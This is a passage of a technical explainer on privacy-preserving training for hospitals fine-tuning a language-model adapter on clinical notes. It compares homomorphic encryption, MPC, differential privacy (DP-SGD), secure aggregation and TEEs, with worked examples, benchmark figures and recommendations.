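The speed of homomorphic encryption (HE) barely depends on the network, because the client sends its data once and receives the result once. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) spends much of its time exchanging messages, but processing texts in large batches reduces the delay per text. HE scaled worse with model size and used the most energy in most settings. Its cost was fairly low and steady, whereas most of MPC's cost came from cloud providers' charges for network traffic.

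MPC probably compares better with HE in training than it does in these figures. The HE tests left the model's weights unencrypted, but any weights that change during training have to be encrypted. Training also normally uses batches, which suit MPC. But MPC training sends a lot of data (terabytes in VeilTune), so HE could still be the better choice if the connection between the parties is slow.

Better hardware should help HE more than MPC, since processors have improved faster than long-distance networks. Researchers have also designed chips specifically for HE, but Huang and colleagues knew of none on the market. They project that even if computation improved 100 times as much as communication, HE would still struggle to match the online phase of MPC with function secret sharing.

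With homomorphic encryption, one company can do all the work, so the hospital doesn't have to find two companies that won't collude against it. The hospital relies instead on the encryption being hard to break and on keeping its key secret. The company still learns the model's design, the batch schedule and how long the run takes.

Neither Mihara nor Rho and colleagues protect against a malicious server. Such a server couldn't read the notes directly, but it could skip steps or run a different computation, and the hospital would have no proof of what it had done.

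### The decryption key and the finished model

In Mihara's design, a single trusted owner creates the keys, encrypts the data and the initial model, and decrypts the result. This suits one hospital that hires one company. If three hospitals shared the system, whoever held the key could read the others' notes by obtaining their ciphertexts. The hospitals would need a scheme that splits the key among them so that decryption requires their cooperation, which Mihara's system doesn't offer.

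The company can't tell whether training is going well, because the error is encrypted too. The key holder can decrypt intermediate results to check, but Mihara warns against letting the decrypted results reach the server's logs. Rho and colleagues partly avoided the problem by first choosing their training settings on unencrypted data, as VeilTune's designers did.

After training, the hospital can download the encrypted adapter and decrypt it. The decrypted adapter runs at full speed, but encryption no longer limits what it reveals about the notes to anyone who receives it.

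Rho and colleagues instead keep the adapter encrypted on the server. The client sends encrypted text, the server runs the model, and the client decrypts the answer. The company can't read the adapter or use it to answer anyone who lacks the key, but running the model this way is slow. Their two-layer model took 26.5 seconds to process one 128-token text on a GPU.

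## Limiting what any observer learns with differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits what the finished model reveals about its training data. It caps how much any one record can change the result of training, so nobody who studies the result can become much more certain that the record was used, however much computing power they have. DP changes what the model learns and usually makes it less accurate, while encryption and protected hardware have little effect on accuracy.

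### The definition as a limit on belief

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call two training sets adjacent if they differ in a single record. A randomized algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any adjacent sets D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose an observer knows every note in the training set except one, and thinks there is an even chance that the hospital also used a particular patient's note. Let δ be zero and ε be ln 3, about 1.1, so that e^ε is 3. Any result is then at most three times as likely with the note as without it. The observer's odds can move from 1:1 to at most 3:1, which is a belief of 75%. In general, a starting belief p can rise to at most

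e^ε · p / (e^ε · p + 1 − p)

An observer who starts out 1% sure can therefore become at most 2.9% sure. With ε = 2, an observer who starts at 50% can reach 88%, and with ε = 8, a common value for published models, 99.97%. An ε of 8 guarantees almost no protection, although real attacks usually reveal far less than the limit allows.

δ lets the limit fail by a small amount. δ should be smaller than one divided by the number of records, because an algorithm that published one of 10,000 notes at random, word for word, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000.

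The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever else the observer knows, and later processing can't weaken it. It doesn't stop people from learning general facts. If the adapter shows that a drug often causes kidney trouble, anyone who knows that a patient takes the drug can infer that the patient is at risk, but they could have done so without that patient's note in the training set.

The definition also leaves open what counts as a record. If the hospital protects each note with an ε of 1 and a patient has ten notes, the ε for the whole patient can be as high as 10. Papers also define adjacent sets in different ways, either by adding a record or by swapping one, and the choice can change ε by a constant factor. Two values of ε are comparable only if they use the same kind of record and the same definition of adjacency.

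### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, modifies the ordinary training step. Here is one step for a model with two parameters.

1. The program picks each note for the batch independently, with a small probability q. Suppose it picks two.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each note and gets (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4).
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length, here 1. The first has length 5, so the program divides it by 5 and gets (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
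4. It adds the clipped gradients, which gives (0.9, 0.4), and then adds random noise from a bell curve to each number. The noise has a standard deviation of σ times the maximum length. With σ = 1, it might draw −0.7 and 1.1, which gives (0.2, 1.5).
5. It divides by the expected batch size, 2, and updates the parameters with (0.1, 0.75).

After each note's gradient is clipped, adding or removing any one note changes the sum of the gradients by at most 1, and noise of about the same size makes that change hard to detect. Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but usually after averaging them, which doesn't limit what a single note contributes.

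In this example, the noise obscures the signal. With a batch of 1,000 notes whose gradients roughly agree, the sum could be hundreds of units long while the noise stayed the same size. Private training therefore works better with very large batches, but these take a lot of computation because the program has to clip each example's gradient separately.

### Adding up the cost of many steps

Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so the trainer needs an accountant, a procedure that computes the total ε for the run. Random sampling greatly lowers this total, because a note with a 1% chance of being in each batch contributes nothing to most steps, and the observer can't tell which steps used it.

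Adding up each step's worst case greatly overstates the total privacy loss. A result's privacy loss is the logarithm of how many times more likely the result is with the note than without it. The loss is positive for some results and negative for others, so it partly cancels over many steps. Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant tracks the whole distribution of the loss, using quantities that add up from step to step, and converts the total to ε and δ only at the end. For batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, it gives an ε of 1.26, while the best general method available before it gives 9.34. If an observer starts out 50% sure that the note is in the data, an ε of 1.26 limits their certainty to 78%, and an ε of 9.34 limits it to 99.99%.

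By their theorem, the total grows roughly as

ε ∝ q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / σ

where T is the number of steps. Training four times as long doubles ε, and so does halving the noise. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists several later accountants that extend the method to other kinds of noise. They change the number that a trainer may report for a run, but the run itself leaks exactly what it did before.

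### Whose view the guarantee covers

The standard analysis assumes an observer who sees the model after every step, so its guarantee holds even against someone who has every checkpoint. Abadi and colleagues also assume the observer knows the training procedure and controls some or even all of the other records. Subtracting one checkpoint from the next reveals only the noisy gradient, and *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), a study of attacks on DP-SGD, explains that applying a noisy gradient to the model causes no further privacy loss. The guarantee also covers Adam's running averages, because the program computes them from noisy gradients.

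The analysis also assumes that three things stay secret:

- the gradients before the noise goes in
- the noise itself
- which examples went into each batch

An observer who learns the noise in the example above can subtract (−0.7, 1.1) from (0.2, 1.5) to recover the exact sum. If the observer learns which notes were in each batch, the benefit of random sampling is lost and ε rises sharply.

Anyone who runs the training program or can read the machine's memory has all three, so DP-SGD gives the hospitals no protection against the cloud company that hosts the run. It protects them from the coordinator only if the noise is added before the coordinator sees an adapter, which raises the separate problem of who adds the noise when nobody trusts the server.

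Checkpoints and network traffic can also weaken the privacy guarantee. Many training programs save the state of the random number generator in each checkpoint so that a crashed run can resume exactly. Anyone who reads such a checkpoint could regenerate the noise for the steps that follow. Large runs also split each batch into pieces and add part of the noise to each piece. With 64 equal shares, the noise on each piece has only an eighth of the standard deviation of the total noise, so the guarantee is much weaker against someone who reads traffic inside the cluster than against someone who sees only the weights in the checkpoints.

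### Noise against gradient inversion

Noise that a hospital adds to its update before sending it can also stop gradient inversion, but only if the hospital adds enough noise. TIGER still recovered most of a passage from slightly noisy gradients.

DP-SGD can add noise much larger than the gradient. Suppose a hospital computes the gradient of one note for an adapter with 120 million parameters, clips it to a length of at most 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of σ = 1 to each value before sending it. The noise has a total length of about √120,000,000, or 11,000. An attacker who searches for text whose gradient resembles the message is matching almost pure noise.

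Membership inference is much easier than reconstruction under the same noise. An attacker who already has a candidate note can compute its gradient and measure only along that direction, where the signal is at most 1 and the noise is about 1. This weak evidence accumulates over many steps, and the accountant's ε bounds the total. A modest ε should therefore leave a wide margin against reconstructing an unknown note, while an ε in the hundreds would leave a much smaller one. This conclusion comes from the arithmetic for one step, not from testing inversion attacks against DP-SGD.

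### Whether hiding the intermediate models helps

Most outsiders see only the final model, but the standard analysis assumes they also see the intermediate ones. If hiding the intermediate models strengthened the privacy guarantee, trainers could add less noise for the same ε.

For simple models, the noise added in later training steps can help hide earlier records. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) proves this for training that handles one record per step and makes a single pass over the data. The proof requires contractive updates, which never move two different models further apart. With 1,000 records, the first record's privacy loss is a thousandth of the last record's, on the scale that the proof uses. Unlike the benefit of random sampling, this protection doesn't depend on keeping the order of the records secret.

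Updates are contractive when the loss is smooth and convex, shaped like a single bowl, and the steps are small enough. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) extended the result to many passes with small batches, for strongly convex losses. Its bound levels off as training continues, whereas the standard ε keeps growing. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so one update can push two nearly identical models toward different ones.

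Annamalai (2024) showed in *It's Our Loss* that no such result can hold for every loss, by designing a loss that makes the model store its own history. In a model with a single parameter equal to 32.4, for example, the 30 is a running tally of the evidence that the target record was in the data, and the 2.4 is the latest noisy value. Each gradient step calculates how strongly the 2.4 points to the record, adds the result to the tally and erases the 2.4. The final parameter then reveals as much as the whole sequence of models. Over 10,000 runs, split between data with the record and data without it, the measured ε matched the standard ε at values of 1, 2, 4 and 10.

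Clipping keeps each record's effect on each update small, so the construction needs a dataset of 10 billion identical records plus the target, which nobody would use in practice. Annamalai leaves open whether the losses people do use behave better.

Other proofs drop convexity but add other restrictions. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, proved that privacy loss levels off if the program moves the parameters back into a bounded region after every step. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, also bound the parameters and require the gradient to change in a controlled way as the parameters change. They don't claim that neural networks meet this condition in general. Without convexity, their bound takes longer to level off and reaches a higher value. These results are compatible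 with Annamalai's, since a bound can level off far above the standard ε for a run of ordinary length.

The benefit of hiding intermediate models also seems to depend on batch size. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) found no benefit when batches are large enough relative to the noise. With small batches there may be some benefit, but a record's privacy loss doesn't fade to zero as it does in the convex case.

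### Audits of the final model

An audit tests how much a training procedure leaks by attacking it. The auditor trains many models with a planted example, called a canary, and many without it, then measures how well an attack tells the two groups apart. The result is a lower bound on the true ε, because a better attack might tell them apart more reliably.

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, audited final models and compared the results with a rule of thumb. The rule treats the loss as if it were linear, so the canary pushes the model the same way in every batch that includes it. An observer with access to only the final model sees just the total push and the total noise. In the run with an ε of 1.26, a canary would be in about 100 of the 10,000 batches, for a total push of 100. The noise adds up to 4 × √10,000 = 400, so the push is only a quarter of the noise.

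| Training run | Batch size | Standard ε | Rule of thumb | Measured by audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 fine-tuned on PersonaChat | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 fine-tuned on PersonaChat | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

For both tasks, the standard ε rose steeply as batches shrank, while the measured leakage barely changed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same, at 79.5% and 78.2%. Steinke and colleagues conclude that huge batches may matter less for privacy than the standard analysis implies. They call their rule a heuristic and constructed cases where it fails, including a malicious dataset that makes the model's parameters record every training step.

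A low audit result does not by itself show that a training run leaks little. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* adds a filter to training that drops examples with suspicious scores. The audited ε fell to about zero with little loss of accuracy, while the proven ε didn't change. The study doesn't settle whether the filtered runs really leak less than the proven bound allows or the audits fail to detect what they leak.

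In October 2026, theorists were still working out how much privacy is lost when an observer sees only the final model. That month, *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) compared its approach with earlier ones that need contractive updates or strong convexity. For a neural network, the ε to rely on is still the one that assumes the observer sees every training step, and an audit of the final model is useful extra evidence that the real leakage is lower.

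### The accuracy cost at scale

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, models trained in the ordinary way classify more than 99% of images correctly. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* cites 2022 figures for private training of 60% with an ε of about 1 and a little over 80% with an ε of about 8.

The largest published test on language is VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters that Google trained privately from the start on the same 13 trillion tokens as its Gemma 2 models. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's technical report, gives an ε of 2.0 and a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with about 518,000 sequences per step, or roughly four passes over the data. Each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch, which is why a σ of only 0.61 could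 give an ε of 2. The δ is close to one divided by the number of sequences, roughly 13 billion, which is about the limit under the usual rule.

The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 26.45 | 39.78 | 38.31 |
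| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.78 | 51.10 | 71.34 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 47.91 | 61.04 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00 | 70.51 | 77.37 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 61.80 | 68.75 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.24 | 6.00 | 39.75 |

Google Research's post announcing VaultGemma describes the model as comparable to models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier, which is slightly generous. VaultGemma beat GPT-2 on three of the six tests, two of them by less than a point, and lost clearly on HellaSwag and ARC-C. Its ARC-C score is close to what random guessing among four answers would produce.

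General benchmarks may also understate the damage to factual knowledge. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.3% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data without DP. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the real articles were written after its release and so can't have been in its training data. The study came out in September 2026 and still used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model.

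Private fine-tuning, which is what the hospitals would do, hurts performance less because the model keeps what it learned in pretraining. Ramesh and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for GPT-J on about 20,000 random Wikipedia articles, plus 355 on science and AI written after the model's training data ended. On articles about AI, the untouched model scored 32.9% and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning scored 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8, so it taught the model little or nothing that the test could detect. This didn't show up in perplexity, on which the private models often did better.

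They also taught GPT-2 thirty invented facts, such as the capitals of made-up countries. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times in training. The small training set exaggerates the difficulty, since a larger one would allow less noise for the same ε. But the hospitals should check whether a private adapter has learned the rare drugs and diagnoses they care about, as well as checking its average score.

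### What a per-sequence guarantee leaves out

Google tested about a million training samples and found no sign that VaultGemma had memorized any of them. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that the test mostly sampled text that appears only once, which models rarely memorize. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 7.6% of the passages, compared with 10.9% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

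This is consistent with Google's guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time and treats repeats as separate. If a passage occurs in five sequences, the effective ε can be as high as 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. According to Google's report, its sampling could include a single document up to seven times. Diwan and colleagues couldn't check how often their passages occurred in VaultGemma's own training data, which isn't public.

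The same problem is worse in clinical notes, because doctors copy text from one note to the next and a patient with a chronic illness may have hundreds of notes. To protect patients, a hospital has to treat all of a patient's notes as one record, clip their combined gradient, and accept more noise or a weaker model.

### Flaws that break the guarantee

A privacy proof applies only if the training program does what the proof assumes. The most common mismatch is in how the program picks its batches. The standard privacy accounting assumes random sampling, in which each example has its own independent chance of being in each batch. Most training software instead shuffles the data and goes through it in order, because fixed batch sizes run faster. Abadi and colleagues (2016) also shuffled their data while assuming random sampling in their analysis, and they disclosed the difference.

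Shuffling puts each training example in exactly one batch per pass, so an observer who can rule out all but one batch knows which one contained it. That inference fails with random sampling, where an example might be in two batches or in none. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, proved that over several passes the true ε of shuffled training can be substantially higher than that of random sampling. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) audited shuffled training with the settings of leading published models and measured leakage up to four times the guarantee those models claimed.

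Random sampling is practical even for large runs. VaultGemma's program sampled examples at random, then padded small batches with blanks or cut large ones to a fixed size. The padding took up less than 2% of each batch. Anyone judging a private run should check that its privacy accounting matches how it formed its batches.

Rounding can also undo the noise. Computers store numbers to a limited number of significant digits, so the values they can store are closer together near zero. Suppose a machine keeps three digits, and the true value is either 0 or 1 depending on whether a note was in the data. If the true value is 0 and the noise is 0.00123, the result is 0.00123. If the true value is 1, the same result would require noise of −0.99877, which the machine can't store. The closest it can store is −0.999, which gives 0.001. An observer who sees 0.00123 knows that the true value was 0, and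 no finite ε bounds that leak. Real machines keep more digits but still have these gaps. Drawing the noise as whole numbers on a fixed grid avoids the problem and suits secure aggregation, which already needs whole numbers.

Timing can also reveal the noise, because some methods of drawing random noise take longer to produce large values. If the noisy total is 9 and the delay shows that the noise had a size of 2, the true total is 7 or 11. Larger batches also take longer to process, so timing can reveal a batch's size unless batches are padded to a fixed size. These timings matter most when training runs inside a protected virtual machine, where the operator can't read the noise but can measure how long each step takes.

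## Choosing and combining protections

No single protection stops every observer in the hospital example. Secure aggregation, TEEs, MPC and HE hide data while training runs, and DP-SGD limits what the results reveal. The table shows how well each one works alone against the observers listed at the start, and under what conditions.

| Observer | Secure aggregation | TEEs | MPC | HE | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
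| Other participants | No, they receive every average | Yes, if intermediate models stay inside | Yes, if intermediate models stay in shares | Yes, if no participant holds the whole key | Up to ε, if every average includes noise |
| Server that combines updates | Hides single updates but not the sum | Yes, if the server's program runs inside | Yes, if the computing parties don't collude | Yes, if it lacks the key | Only if participants add noise before sending |
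| Cloud operator or hired computing party | No | Yes, apart from side channels and physical attacks | Yes, if the parties don't collude | Yes | No |
| Another tenant | No | Mostly, but timing still leaks | Yes, sees shares at most | Yes, sees ciphertext at most | No |
| Someone with physical access | No | Not against a probe on the memory bus | Yes, if they reach only one party's machines | Yes | No |
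| Holder of every checkpoint | No | Yes, if the program encrypts them | Yes, if nobody combines the shares | Yes, without the key | Up to ε, if the noise can't be regenerated |
| Holder of the final model alone | No | No | No | No | Up to ε |
| Measured cost | 1.73 times the traffic | Training steps 11 to 24% longer | 60 seconds for 32 short sentences | 61 seconds for one 128-token text | 52% instead of 71% on easy science questions |

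The figures come from very different jobs, so they give only a rough sense of scale. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated the traffic for 1,024 phones, and Asad and Grunseid timed models of about 40 billion parameters on eight GPUs. The MPC figure is for VeilTune, which trained a small adapter on a 24-layer model, and the HE figure is for the two-layer model that Rho and colleagues trained. The DP-SGD scores compare VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size.

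### Hiding the computation and limiting the result

The row for the final model follows from what the security proofs cover. A proof for secure aggregation, MPC or HE shows that a party learns no more during the run than it could work out from the agreed output alone. If that output is an adapter that reproduces a sentence from a patient's file, the protocol still meets its proven guarantee.

By contrast, the proof for DP-SGD covers only what the program releases, not the notes and noise-free gradients in the machine's memory.

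*SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning*, a review by Staab, Jovanović and colleagues of methods for collecting and keeping less data, orders observers by when they get access. A protection that works against the party collecting the data often covers later observers too, especially if the full data never leave their owner. A protection designed against whoever holds the finished model assumes that every earlier party is trustworthy. Anyone who wants protection against both the collector and the holder of the finished model therefore has to decide at what stage to add noise and who can see the data before then.

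### Who adds the noise

Suppose 10,000 phones each send one number, and the total needs noise with a standard deviation of 10 to hide any one phone's contribution. There are three usual ways to add this noise.

| Arrangement | Noise each phone adds | Noise in the total | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | None | 10 | The server, which sees every number |
| Local | 10 | 1,000 | Nobody else |
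| Distributed | 0.1 | 10 | The aggregation protocol and most other phones |

Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of contributors, so when each of 10,000 phones adds local noise of 10, the total noise is 10 × √10,000 = 1,000. In the distributed arrangement, each phone adds noise of only 0.1, which is far too little to protect its own message. Secure aggregation hides the individual messages, so the server sees only the total, which has enough noise.

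*Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) notes that distributed noise can match the accuracy of central noise for sums but not for harder problems. Training is partly a harder problem, because the best private training methods need either secret random sampling of participants or a record of earlier rounds. Both are difficult to arrange across many devices, as *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) explains. Models trained with distributed noise have therefore been less accurate than those trained with central noise for the same privacy guarantee.

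The number of participants matters most for the local arrangement. If three hospitals each add the full noise to their own updates, the total noise is only about 1.7 times (√3) what a trusted server would have added. With 10,000 phones, it is 100 times as much.

Google has used both local and central noise to find new words typed on Gboard, its phone keyboard, a task that involves counting words rather than training a model. Under the older method, phones added noise before uploading, which gave an ε of 10 per device per day against a server that inspected individual reports. It took weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users. The replacement, described in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025), adds noise centrally inside a TEE. Its ε is ln 3 per device per week, and it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

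The older guarantee was weak, but it didn't depend on any hardware, while the newer one fails if someone breaks into the TEE.

### Noise under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation works on whole numbers that wrap around at a limit, and ordinary noise takes fractional values of any size. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, worked out how to fit the two together. Each participant does the following:

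1. It clips its update to a maximum length c.
2. It rotates the update using random signs that everyone knows, which spreads large values evenly over all the positions, so that few of them reach the limit and wrap around.
3. It scales the values and rounds them at random. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise, so the rounding is right on average.
4. It adds whole-number noise from a discrete version of the bell curve.
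5. It wraps the result around at the limit and sends it through secure aggregation.

The server then undoes the rotation and scaling on the total.

The sum of noise values drawn from discrete bell curves doesn't exactly follow a discrete bell curve, which complicated the privacy proof. An earlier design avoided this by giving all participants the same secret seed to generate one shared noise value, but any participant could then regenerate the noise and subtract it from the published total. Kairouz and colleagues let each participant draw its own noise and proved that the sum is close enough to a discrete bell curve. When two noise values with a variance of 3 each are added, the probabilities differ from those of a discrete bell curve by at most about one part in a trillion.

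Ignoring the small effect of rounding, the guarantee for one round is approximately

ε_c ≈ c / (σ · √h)

where σ is the standard deviation of each participant's noise and h is the number of honest participants whose noise is in the sum. The subscript marks a different scale, concentrated differential privacy, which makes it easier to add up rounds. The ordinary ε is at most ε_c²/2 + ε_c · √(2 ln(1/δ)). With c = 1, σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives:

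| Honest participants | ε_c | Ordinary ε for one round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 11.6 |

The table also shows that collusion weakens the guarantee. Participants who cooperate can subtract the noise they added along with their own updates. If 50 of 100 collude, the guarantee weakens only slightly. If two of three hospitals collude, they are left with the third hospital's update and its small share of the noise, and ε rises from 6.2 to 11.6.

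Dropouts have the same effect, because the total lacks the noise they would have added. If 30 of 100 participants drop out, ε_c rises by about 20%. The server can add the missing noise before it passes the result to others, but it has already seen the less noisy total. Fake participants weaken the guarantee in the same way.

In the experiments, 16 bits per value were generally enough to match central noise. One experiment used handwriting from 3,400 people, 100 of whom took part in each round. With only 12 bits, however, almost every run failed to converge when training a model to predict tags for questions on the Stack Overflow website.

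The privacy guarantee can still be weak when the noise matches central noise. In a larger experiment with 1,000 participants per round, total noise of about 0.5 times the clipping length gave an ε of around 10, and 0.3 times gave 234. The setting meant to preserve accuracy used only about 0.07 times the clipping length, so its ε must have been higher than 234. Google's Smart Text Selection also had an ε in the hundreds.

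These figures also include the privacy gained from random sampling. Kairouz and colleagues point out that this gain applies against an analyst who receives the results, but usually not against the server, because the server contacts the participants itself. The same run therefore has a larger ε against the server than against the analyst, so it helps to check which one a project reports.

### Noise inside a TEE

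*How to DP-fy Your Data*, a 2025 guide to making private synthetic data, describes TEEs as a way to avoid the fragility and overhead of distributed noise. A program in a TEE can add central noise without anyone having to trust the company that runs the server. In the design by Eichner and colleagues, each phone downloads a query, an access policy and an attestation for a program called the ledger, which runs in a TEE and holds the decryption keys. The phone checks the attestation and the policy, then encrypts and uploads its data. Like the hospital's key broker, the ledger releases the key only to attested programs that the policy allows.

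The policy also has to limit how often programs use the data, because an operator can remove most of the central noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 1. Reusing the same noise every time prevents this, but the operator can then run the query with and without one person and subtract the answers. If the answers are 47 and 44, that person contributed exactly 3. The operator could also feed in 100 copies of one person's data, which multiplies that person's influence on the total.

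A policy might therefore allow only one use, by a program that guarantees an ε of at most 1. The ledger keeps its record of past uses in the same memory as the keys, so an operator who restarts the ledger to erase the record also loses the keys. Google runs the ledger as several copies that must agree, so that one crash doesn't destroy everyone's uploads.

Adding all the noise inside the TEE handles fake participants better than distributed noise does, because the guarantee for a real phone holds even if every other phone is fake. This setup also allows secret code, such as a company's own model, as long as that code processes one person's data at a time, keeps no data from one person to the next, and runs before the clipping and noise.

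*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system built that way. A Gemma language model in a TEE sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app into topics, and analysts get only noisy totals, with an ε of 1 per user. Analysts can reword the model's instructions freely, but even instructions designed to single out one user would reveal little, because that user can shift the totals only slightly.

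TEEs were used for counting before they were used for training. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) suggested that they could extend federated learning to large language models, which phones can't train themselves. In September 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data* reported a live test of an English model for Gboard's autocorrection and word prediction. Google collected the uploads before training on them in TEEs, so it could order the data to suit the private training algorithm. Training was three times as fast as for the production model and used a third of the privacy budget, while the main usability measures stayed level. This is the best published evidence that combining TEEs with differential privacy works for training at scale, though a keyboard model is much smaller than the hospitals' model.

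Eichner and colleagues left side channels and physical attacks out of scope. Bell-Clark and colleagues, who work on the same Google platform, showed how a side channel can leak a user's data before the noise is added. Several TEEs each count part of the data and send their encrypted partial counts to another TEE, which adds the noise. Suppose an insider has filled one TEE with fake users who all use Android. That TEE's partial count is 190 bytes long if the one real user fits an existing group, such as Reddit on Android, but 217 bytes long if that user is on Reddit on an iPhone, which needs a new group. The insider can see the length on the network without decrypting the count.

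Google fixed this by padding each message with a random number of bytes so that its length satisfies differential privacy. Bell-Clark and colleagues also propose randomizing when the program requests more memory, since the timing reveals how many groups there are. They list message timing and memory access patterns as open problems. Their fixes cover grouped totals, not training.

The one-message protocol that Google Research runs for Android's safety statistics also protects data if the TEE fails. Someone who broke into the TEE would find only encrypted individual reports, because small committees of phones hold the information needed to unlock the total, and they release it only with noise added. So far the method handles sums, so a program that needs each person's raw data, such as one that computes gradients on the server, can't use it.

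### Voting on labels instead of sharing updates

CaPC, which Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues published in 2021, combines cryptography and noise for institutions that don't want to train a shared model. Suppose a hospital has a scan it can't classify. It encrypts the scan, and each of the other hospitals runs its own model on the ciphertext using HE. An MPC step turns each answer into one vote and splits the votes into shares, which go to the asking hospital and a third party called the privacy guardian. The guardian adds noise to the vote totals while they are still in shares. The asking hospital learns only the winning label, which it can use to train its own model.

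One patient's record can change at most one hospital's vote, so the noise has to hide only one vote. But if the guardian colludes with the asking hospital, they can combine their shares and read the exact count. CaPC also needs many voters, because with three hospitals each question gets only two votes, and noise large enough to hide one of them would often change the winner.

### What a selection tool compares

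Some tools try to automate the choice. Njungle, Jahns and colleagues (2025), in *Prismo*, collected data on 74 systems for privacy-preserving machine learning and built a website that ranks them. Users first filter by technique, model type, threat model, dataset, support for training and open-source status. Prismo then scores what remains on six factors, which users can weight:

- accuracy when Njungle and colleagues ran the system themselves
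- accuracy in the original paper
- whether the system protects the data, the model or both
- whether it assumes malicious parties (1 point), honest-but-curious ones (0.75) or honest-but-curious ones with a trusted third party (0.5)
- whether it supports training as well as inference
- whether the code is open source

Running the code is a useful check, because other researchers have managed to reproduce few published systems. But the ranking leaves out most of what the hospitals need to know. The website displays memory use and network traffic, but they don't affect the score, because Njungle and colleagues found no fair way to compare them across different models and networks. The privacy budget doesn't affect the score either, so a DP system doesn't lose points for an ε of 200.

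Prismo also counts a system as protecting data if it does so during either training or inference. This criterion doesn't distinguish between hiding notes from a cloud operator and limiting what the finished adapter reveals. The hospitals have to choose a kind of protection themselves, and Prismo can then help them find software.

### Three answers for the hospitals

In the first case, the hospitals trust the companies that host their machines but not the coordinator. They can use the 2017 secure aggregation protocol, exchange keys when they sign their contract, and require all three to take part in every round. The coordinator could still try gradient inversion on a sum of only three updates, so one of the hospitals could run the server instead. In an honest run, that hospital learns nothing from the sum beyond the average it receives anyway.

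Whether to add differential privacy depends on who gets the adapter. If a fourth hospital or the public will receive it, each hospital should run DP-SGD on its own notes and treat all of a patient's notes as one record. Averaging can't weaken that guarantee, and it holds even if the other two hospitals collude, but it requires about 1.7 times the noise needed with a trusted server. Splitting the noise as Kairouz and colleagues do would save little here and would weaken the guarantee against collusion. Their published method also hides a participant's whole update, so a hospital would have to hide thousands of patients at once, which takes far more noise.

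If the adapter stays with the three hospitals under contract, leaving out the noise is defensible, because GPT-J learned almost nothing new from private fine-tuning at an ε of 8. The hospitals would be accepting the risk that staff at one could test whether a known patient's note was in another hospital's data.

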